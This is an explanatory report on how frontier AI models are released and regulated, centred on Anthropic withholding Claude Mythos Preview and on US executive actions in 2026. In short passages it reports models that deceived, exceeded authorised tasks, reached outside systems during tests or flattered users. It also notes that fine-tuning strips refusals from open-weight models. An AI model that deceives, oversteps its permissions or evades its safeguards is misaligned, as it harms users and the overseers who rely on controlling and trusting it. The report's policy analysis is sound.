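# Rules for Releasing Powerful AI Models, and How Fast Open-Weight Rivals Reproduce Withheld Capabilities

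## What counts as releasing an AI model, and what can a rule on it require?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. These models write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the strongest ones. Releasing a model means giving people outside the company some way to use it. The way a company chooses determines how much control it keeps afterwards, and governments have begun to write rules about that choice. The subject became more urgent in April 2026, when the US company Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release.

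### Weights, and who gets to use them

The core of a model is its weights, the numbers that a developer adjusts during training and that determine how the model turns a request into an answer. Training is the expensive part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored as files, and anyone with a copy and access to powerful enough computers can run and alter the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

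Release is a matter of degree. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models that anyone can download along with their training data and code. Bengio and colleagues count seven. Four positions along that range are enough to understand the rules on release.

Under internal use, only the developer's own staff work with the model, and the public may not know that it exists. An intruder could still steal the weights and would then have the model without its safeguards against misuse (trained refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans). Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

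Under a restricted release, the developer chooses who can use the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing but still described it as an "unreleased frontier model". Lawmakers who regulate "release" have to decide whether this kind of limited access counts. OpenAI runs a broader scheme. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced the scheme's extension to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, in tiers based on how thoroughly users have verified their identity. Users in the top tiers can get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of a public model that refuses fewer security requests.

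A public service is open to anyone who signs up, often for a fee. Users reach the model through a website, an app, or an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. The weights stay on servers the developer controls. A model that outsiders can use only through its developer's service is called a closed model.

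The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues reserve that term for releases that also include materials such as the training code and data, under a permissive licence. Most developers of open-weight models don't meet all of these conditions. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with restrictive licences. A developer can sue people who break the terms of such a licence, but has no means of stopping them from doing so.

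### What the developer can still do afterwards

| Kind of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | Anything, including never releasing it |
| Restricted release | Vetted users or partners | Choose the users, monitor and filter requests, ban accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Public service | Anyone who signs up | Monitor and filter requests, ban accounts, change or withdraw the model |
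| Downloadable weights | Anyone with a copy and the hardware | Publish a newer version, ask hosting sites to delete copies |

Developers can monitor the use of a closed model because requests pass through systems that they run or can inspect. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says that the company's staff investigate suspicious activity, ban the accounts behind it, improve the filters and share findings with governments and other firms. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of all its bans in that year. Monitoring caught these users, but only after they had already put the model to use.

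In *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for a vetted-access programme, OpenAI concedes that screening applicants by identity and professional purpose will not prevent all misuse. In April 2026 it also warned that it might limit access to its more permissive models where it could not see who was using them or why, such as when customers came through another company's platform.

A developer can also change or withdraw a closed model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than three million downloads a month. If evaluators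 had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could only have issued a corrected version and hoped that people adopted it. Governments can also make use of a developer's control over closed models. In June 2026 Anthropic turned off two closed models for every customer after a US government order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Developers who release a model's weights lose the ability to fully withdraw it. In the *gpt-oss model card*, which accompanied its open-weight release, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could retrain the model to get past its refusals, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or "revoke access". In April 2024, Microsoft published a model called WizardLM 2, found that it had skipped a required test for toxic output, and deleted the files within hours. By then several people had downloaded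 the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Takedowns still have some effect. Bengio and colleagues say that when hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face remove a model, many casual users never find another copy, though motivated users do.

The safeguards are no more durable. Filters and monitors are separate programs that run alongside a model, and a user with a private copy can leave them out. Refusals are part of the weights, but further training can remove them, and Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for that purpose. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's refusals accidentally. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body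 that tests frontier models, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that safeguards had barely hindered its staff in hacking tests of recent open-weight models.

The remaining option is to take precautions before publication. For instance, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which Bengio and colleagues report is ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defences added later. This method looks promising where the dangerous knowledge can be separated from other knowledge, as in parts of biology. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can work for hacking, because the knowledge attackers need is hard to separate from the knowledge defenders need.

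Open release also has benefits. According to AISI, users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work, pay only for computing, study its internals for safety research, and rely on a tool that no provider can alter or discontinue. That last benefit exists because open release is irreversible. A hospital can count on still having the model next year, but the same permanence lets criminals keep using it.

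### Six things a rule can require

Laws give authorities very different amounts of power over ordinary products. Six levels, from least to most intrusive, cover most of the range.

| Step | What it means | A familiar product |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose | The maker publishes specified information | Packaged food: the maker prints the ingredients on the label |
| Notify | The maker informs an authority | Cosmetics: companies in the EU enter each product in an official database before selling it |
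| Submit to testing | An outside body examines the product | Toys: US makers must have an accepted laboratory test children's toys |
| Obtain approval | The maker may not sell until an authority agrees | Medicines: a drug company needs a regulator's consent before marketing a new drug |
| Be blocked | An authority may forbid a particular sale that needed no approval | Imported food: US inspectors can refuse a shipment at the border |
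| Be recalled | An authority can order a product off the market after sale | Cars: a regulator can make the manufacturer call back vehicles with a dangerous defect |

Rules that require only disclosure, notification or testing leave the decision to release with the developer. A bad test result doesn't prevent a release unless another rule gives it that effect, as US law does for toys, which cannot be sold if they fail. Approval requirements and blocking powers both let an authority veto a release. A developer that needs approval must wait for the authority to decide, whereas under a power to block, the release goes ahead unless officials learn of it in time and act.

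A car recall works because the manufacturer can contact each car's registered owner and nobody can copy a car. Recalls also work on closed models, as Anthropic's customers saw in June 2026, but they achieve very little on open-weight models. An order could make the developer and the large hosting sites delete their copies, but everyone else's would keep running. A rule meant to keep dangerous weights out of circulation therefore has to take effect before publication, at one of the earlier steps. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly concludes that developers have to set their margin of safety differently when they cannot correct a mistake afterwards.

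A rule can be binding or voluntary regardless of how much it requires. A binding rule is a legal duty backed by a penalty or an enforceable order. A voluntary commitment is a promise to a government, the public or other companies, such as the safety promises AI developers made at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Breaking such a promise may damage a company's reputation, but no court will enforce it unless a law gives it legal force.

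A company's own policy is weaker still in one respect, because the company writes, interprets and can rewrite it. Most large developers now have one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes these policies as sets of if-then commitments, in which the company promises to take stated measures if tests show that a model has passed a stated level of dangerous capability. The measures range from limiting access to verified users to withholding the model from the public. Such a policy can therefore demand more than most laws do, but it binds only one company, and a competitor with a laxer policy, or none, remains free to publish. Zhang adds that it is unclear whether such commitments would hold under pressure.

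Binding rules are newer and less common than company policies. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety policies in 2025, while only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn any of these practices into law. Zhang finds that governments addressing the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction have mostly required transparency and have seldom prescribed particular safeguards. Most of the early law is therefore on the lowest steps of the scale.

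### Offensive cyber capability

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of a capability that combines several skills. One is finding flaws in software, which are mistakes in the code that let an outsider do something its programmers never intended. Another is turning a flaw into a working attack, which is usually harder because many flaws only cause a crash. The most demanding is running a whole attack across a network, which means getting in, moving from one computer to the next, and reaching the data or machinery the attacker wants, while staying on task when something goes wrong.

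A model may be strong in one of these and weak in another, so testers measure them separately. AISI sets short tasks, ranging from ones a technically trained beginner could solve to ones that require an expert with ten years' experience. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must complete an attack by itself. One range has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. The ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so succeeding on one proves less than breaking into a well-guarded company would. Misuse is also uneven. Of the 832 banned accounts that Anthropic studied, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malicious software, but only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already entered.

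Defenders need all of these skills. A software company has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and a working attack is the best proof that the repair is urgent. Clients hire security firms to break into their networks and show them the weak points. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and that the model got better at both exploiting and patching flaws because of general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer cannot easily remove the offensive skills and sell the rest, and any company that builds a much better programming model is probably also building a better hacking model, even if it doesn't intend to.

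Safeguards have the same problem. A filter strict enough to stop attackers will also block people trying to protect their own systems, because it is seldom clear from a single request which kind of user sent it. OpenAI calls cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, which is the basic argument for vetted access.

Vetted access, however, controls only one company's model and doesn't stop other developers from catching up. By July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models it had tested were only four to seven months behind the closed ones in hacking skill. For any given release, we therefore need to find out whether any authority could have stopped it and whether stopping it would have kept the capability from spreading.

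## Who decided that Claude Mythos should be withheld?

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 on its own judgement. No regulator blocked the release, and the company's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a closely related model to the public, again on its own judgement.

### From restricted preview to public release

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos on 24 February. Before giving them access, the company spent 24 hours checking that the model would not damage its internal systems, a precaution it had never taken before, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model. In later tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help, so Anthropic decided to give it only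 to a small group of partners.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. It wrote that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security and another in a line of code in video software that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level before long, and it wanted the makers of critical software to repair their flaws first. It hoped to sell models of that class widely once it had filters that could catch the most dangerous outputs.

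Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic extended access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and limited all of them to cybersecurity work. It offered up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). It also promised a public report within 90 days on what it had learned.

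On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners, starting with those in Glasswing. Both are built on the same new set of weights, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair explains that Fable 5 runs behind classifiers, programs that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, building frontier AI models, and distillation (training another model on Fable's outputs). When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Customers who connect their own software get a refusal unless they have arranged a fallback.

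Anthropic released Mythos 5 after becoming more confident in its filters, its head of product management for research, Dianne Na Penn, told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The model was no safer than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic rated it modestly better at hacking tasks. The system card describes breaking the cyber safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", a judgement that draws on attempts by Anthropic's staff, AISI and outside bug hunters. Anthropic acknowledged that it had favoured broad filters over precise ones to launch sooner. It reported that at least 95% of sessions never triggered a fallback, but security professionals and biologists presumably ran into the filters far more often than that average suggests.

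Anthropic has since widened access, apart from an interruption in June caused by a US government order. On 6 October it opened a three-tier verification programme that security teams can apply to, and said Glasswing's members would move into one of the tiers.

### Was Mythos overhyped?

Some experts did not believe Anthropic's explanation for withholding Mythos. The security specialist Bruce Schneier called it a marketing stunt, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The AI researcher Yann LeCun dismissed the reaction as "drama" and argued that smaller or cheaper models could do similar things, according to *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. Others accepted Anthropic's reasoning, including the software developer Simon Willison, who thought the restriction sounded necessary.

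News that a model is too powerful to sell is very good advertising for an AI company, and Nolan notes that Anthropic had filed confidential papers for a stock market listing just over a week before the June release. But a company can also profit from a true claim, so a marketing motive is only weak evidence that the claim was false.

A second suspicion, that Mythos Preview cost too much to run for the general public, could explain only part of what Anthropic did. The prices give it some support. Anthropic charged partners five times what it charged for Opus 4.8, and by June it was selling both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for well under half the preview's price, at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. High running costs could explain a small launch, but not why Anthropic limited its partners to security work or why it still blocks hacking requests on Fable 5, which has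 the same weights and price as Mythos 5.

The most serious objection, that Anthropic overstated what the model could do, can be checked against public evidence. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compiles that evidence up to June and combines about fifteen tests into one index. Most of the tests measure how well a model turns a flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Anthropic designed one of the four tests behind much of the Mythos result, but another was AISI's set of cyber ranges, which Anthropic does not control.

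Epoch AI gives two reasons why some people found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equally good. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger one that partners received in April. Several of the tests were also too easy by then, so both models scored near the maximum.

The evidence is much weaker on finding flaws, the other half of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI found that reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a great deal of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code. In curl, a heavily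 audited networking tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

The sceptics have a good case on finding flaws, where Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview was better mostly because it raised fewer false alarms and judged which flaws were serious. Their case on building attacks is poor, and this ability matters more for the decision to withhold, because a model that quickly turns flaws into attacks leaves defenders less time to install patches. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities were widely available, everyone would probably have to patch much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

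### A decision outside the safety policy

Anthropic states in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that the April decision to withhold the model "does not stem from" the requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's written policy for dangerous models.

The reason is that the RSP contains no threshold for hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which was still current in December, lists four abilities that call for stronger protections:

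- helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons
- replacing the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to make new ones
- sabotage by AI systems that have wide access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act on their own
- automating or greatly accelerating the work of large research teams

Earlier versions of the policy did mention cyber operations, as an ability that Anthropic was still assessing. Version 3.0 removed those references, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The company gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest it may have come to think that such risks were unlikely to be catastrophic. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the day staff began using the early Mythos. The timing may be a coincidence, but it meant that the policy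 no longer mentioned hacking when the company began using a model that was unusually good at it.

Readers of the footnote drew different conclusions. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one reading was that the RSP had failed to govern the release. A commenter replied that the policy was not about the specific kind of threat the model posed. Both can be right, because the company acted cautiously but nothing in its policy would have stopped it from acting otherwise. Five days before the announcement, it had added a clarification to the RSP that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes).

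### How a test result becomes a release decision

Where a threshold does exist, the process works roughly as follows. Staff test several versions of a model, including one not trained to refuse requests, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. They also run trials with human experts and bring in outside testers. Specialists write up the results, colleagues criticise the draft, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, decides how the findings affect the company's assessment of the risk. If the model has passed a threshold, it needs the protections the policy requires.

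The June release shows how much judgement this involves. Anthropic treated the new model as able to help with known biological and chemical weapons, and applied the filters and security measures that the RSP prescribes for that level. It was harder to decide whether the model had reached the threshold for new weapons. In one exercise, six pairs, each made up of a biologist and an AI specialist, used the model to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three pairs with generalist biologists did better than all three pairs with specialists in plant disease, which suggests that the model made up for the missing expertise. Anthropic still concluded that the model fell short of the threshold, because it was weak at generating open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors. The company said this judgement was much less clear than it had been for earlier models, and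 added new biology filters anyway.

Anthropic had also redefined the test it had to pass, rewriting that threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the release. It said the new wording tracked the danger better, and it had announced in April that a revision was likely, so there is no need to assume bad faith.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on any release that depends on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The board and the trust have to approve the assessment only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals' models already pose. The two executives also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves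 after consulting the trust. Anthropic put five versions of the policy into force between February and July 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) do set thresholds for hacking ability. At OpenAI, a model reaches the "High" level if it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of valuable flaws. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before it releases the model. An internal advisory group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. A model like Mythos would therefore probably have triggered a written requirement at either company, though each company interprets its own requirements.

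These policies also depend on what competitors do. Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic had implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, with an exception in case rivals did not match its precautions. It dropped that commitment in February, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, careless ones would determine how fast the field moved. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise that if it has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview did not meet that description. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

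Williams and Freund came to think that it was better for Anthropic to admit these limits than to keep a promise it would not honour. Their main remaining worry is that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of its public reports. A dispute over timing shows the difficulty. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of missing a deadline in the RSP. The policy calls for such a discussion when Anthropic deploys a significantly more capable model, and some partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the system card appeared. Whether their access counted as deployment is a question of interpretation, and the RSP assigns those to the Responsible Scaling Officer. (Anthropic keeps a separate document for its legal duties.)

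### Other models that companies held back

The best-known precedent is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only a small version at first. Critics accused it of seeking publicity then, too. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In August, two recent Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full model, so the delay was no longer keeping such a model from the public when OpenAI released the original.

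OpenAI was deciding whether to publish weights, while Anthropic was deciding who could use a closed model. Companies had usually given the public access to such models. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, called the Glasswing launch a departure from how proprietary frontier models had reached the market.

A week after that launch, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users, but it withheld less, because the ordinary GPT-5.4 was already public. Anthropic adopted a similar division in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

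In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited a newspaper account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. Vetting customers does little about this kind of problem, since the model might misbehave even for a trustworthy user. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

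Anthropic gave both kinds of reason on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its newest model. Amodei wrote that without better safeguards, criminals were more likely to misuse the model, and it was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a delay to the public release and limits on use by employees, while Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks to training. Amodei said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. The delay was again Anthropic's own choice, but Amodei suggested that new legislation could give a federal body the power to decide when a pause is warranted.

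## Does a US developer need federal approval to release a model?

As of December 2026, no federal law requires a US company to get approval before releasing an AI model. Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, provides for a voluntary government review and includes a clause that bars interpreting the order as a licensing system. Officials have still influenced releases. In June 2026 they asked OpenAI to limit a new model to customers the government had cleared, and they used export controls to make Anthropic cut off access to two of its models.

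### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order was a change of direction for the Trump administration. On its first day in office, the administration had rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government, calling it overly burdensome, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

Much of the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns the government's own cyber defences. Agencies must strengthen their networks, and the Treasury must form a clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a review process for new models.

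Officials first develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company cannot look up the threshold. The secrecy may be useful because it is harder to train a model to a test that nobody outside government has seen. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies could try to game benchmarks to get around regulation.

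The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model is over the threshold. The director first consults other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. The decision depends only on the model's cyber ability, so the problems that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September, such as deception, would not have put it over the threshold.

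The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order places this period before a restricted release, though news reports often describe it as 30 days before release in general. For Mythos Preview, the period would have ended before the Glasswing partners received the model. The order sets no length for the partner stage and no date for public release.

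The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure. Another section directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Anthropic had pursued a similar aim two months earlier with Glasswing, a private programme.

All of this is optional for the company. The order contains no procedure for a model that does badly in the tests, and gives officials no power to extend the 30 days or refuse a release. It reaches the third step, testing, on the six-step scale from disclosure to recall, and only for companies that volunteer. Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

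That clause protects companies less than it seems to. It limits what officials can do under section 3, but section 5 preserves any powers other laws give them. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a company that thought it was facing a licensing scheme could not sue over a breach of the clause, though it might be able to challenge the scheme under another law.

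Federal testing of unreleased models predates this order. Earlier in 2026, the Commerce Department announced that developers had signed agreements to let its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test models before deployment (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). *AI Governance by Phone Call*, which recounts the announcement, describes the draft order as an extension of that arrangement. The order nevertheless puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models it covers. It never mentions CAISI, and the Commerce Department's only role is as one of several bodies that the lead agencies consult.

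### The draft that Trump refused to sign

Trump had been due to sign an earlier version on 21 May. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), that draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a covered model, and some industry officials had pushed to cut this to 14 days. The draft contained the same clause ruling out licensing.

The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on a worry in the industry that a voluntary review could become licensing in practice, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters he did not want to do anything to get in the way of the country's lead.

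Other allies of the president wanted a stricter order. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged Trump to make testing of advanced models mandatory. The order Trump signed on 2 June cut the maximum from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials consulted. BGR found no other notable differences in the section on new models.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who both work at law schools, thought even the 90-day version was worthwhile, though they accepted that a company that took part would release its models later than a rival that did not. They also doubted that CAISI had enough staff, citing a recent stretch in which developers released six models in three months. They worried more about having no order at all, arguing that officials would still want access to powerful models and would get it through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case.

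### A framework that most developers have not seen

Officials had until the start of August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House announced that it had met the deadline, but would not disclose what the framework contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the final version with a somewhat larger group that included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House has no plans to publish the framework, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

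Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, which draws on their accounts, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts such models after release. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out each review. They encouraged companies to submit models that were as close as possible to public release.

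During the 30 days, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own employees. If that is right, the limit on access could be the most burdensome part of the framework, because developers use unreleased models internally. Anthropic's staff, for example, used an early version of Mythos for six weeks before the company announced it. The limit would also bring some government oversight to internal use, which many earlier AI governance proposals had neglected.

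The exclusion of open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, those from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But Chinese companies were unlikely to give the NSA unreleased models voluntarily, so including open models would mainly have affected American developers.

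Some of those developers are unsure whether being left out of the process helps them. They face fewer obstacles than their closed rivals, which could help them catch up. But customers may come to prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval, and open-weight companies do not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. Smaller companies also complain that a few dominant firms are shaping the rules in private conversations with officials.

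Critics with very different views of regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under the previous administration. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a frontier AI bill, wanted a civilian agency in charge so that people could see and question its decisions.

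A White House official responded that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft. The official defended the secrecy, telling Axios that officials had no intention of broadcasting something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The order doesn't require them to publish the framework, but without it a company planning its next model can't work out beforehand whether the model is covered, although under the order it should be able to ask.

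### The September accord and its deadlines

The administration's next step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, was also voluntary. ("Super intelligence" is now the federal government's official term for AI.) Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord asks companies to keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests.

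It sets out four layers of control but originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some dates at a meeting on 3 December with the government's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies from a White House statement, which names SpaceX in place of xAI.

| What the accord asks of each company | What the company agreed to do in December |
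|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
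| An independent committee of the board to oversee the controls and receive the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a committee meeting by 31 January 2027 |

A company that misses these dates faces no stated penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The dates are also easy to meet. A company must hire an auditor by the end of December but has no deadline for completing an audit. The board committees only "aim" to meet, according to a White House statement quoted by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post).

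The accord would affect releases only indirectly. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes problems the auditors find, but none of the four layers requires those fixes before a release. An outside auditor with access to a company's controls could still discover things that officials and the public would otherwise miss, especially if the findings reach someone outside the company. The White House's published dates include none for reporting the results to the government.

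The Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has few visible powers of its own. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending about 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. The task force's leaders warned companies that delayed notification of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, is building a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches and other problems. At its first meeting, the task force also agreed to commission a report on AI risk but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

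The accord offered something to both supporters and critics of regulation. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The accord mentions that laws or regulations might eventually follow, which leaves room for a stricter federal system, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

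### Is this licensing in practice?

Some critics think the US government already licenses frontier models without admitting it. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, says the country has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, says officials are using existing legal powers to create a "backdoor" licensing regime.

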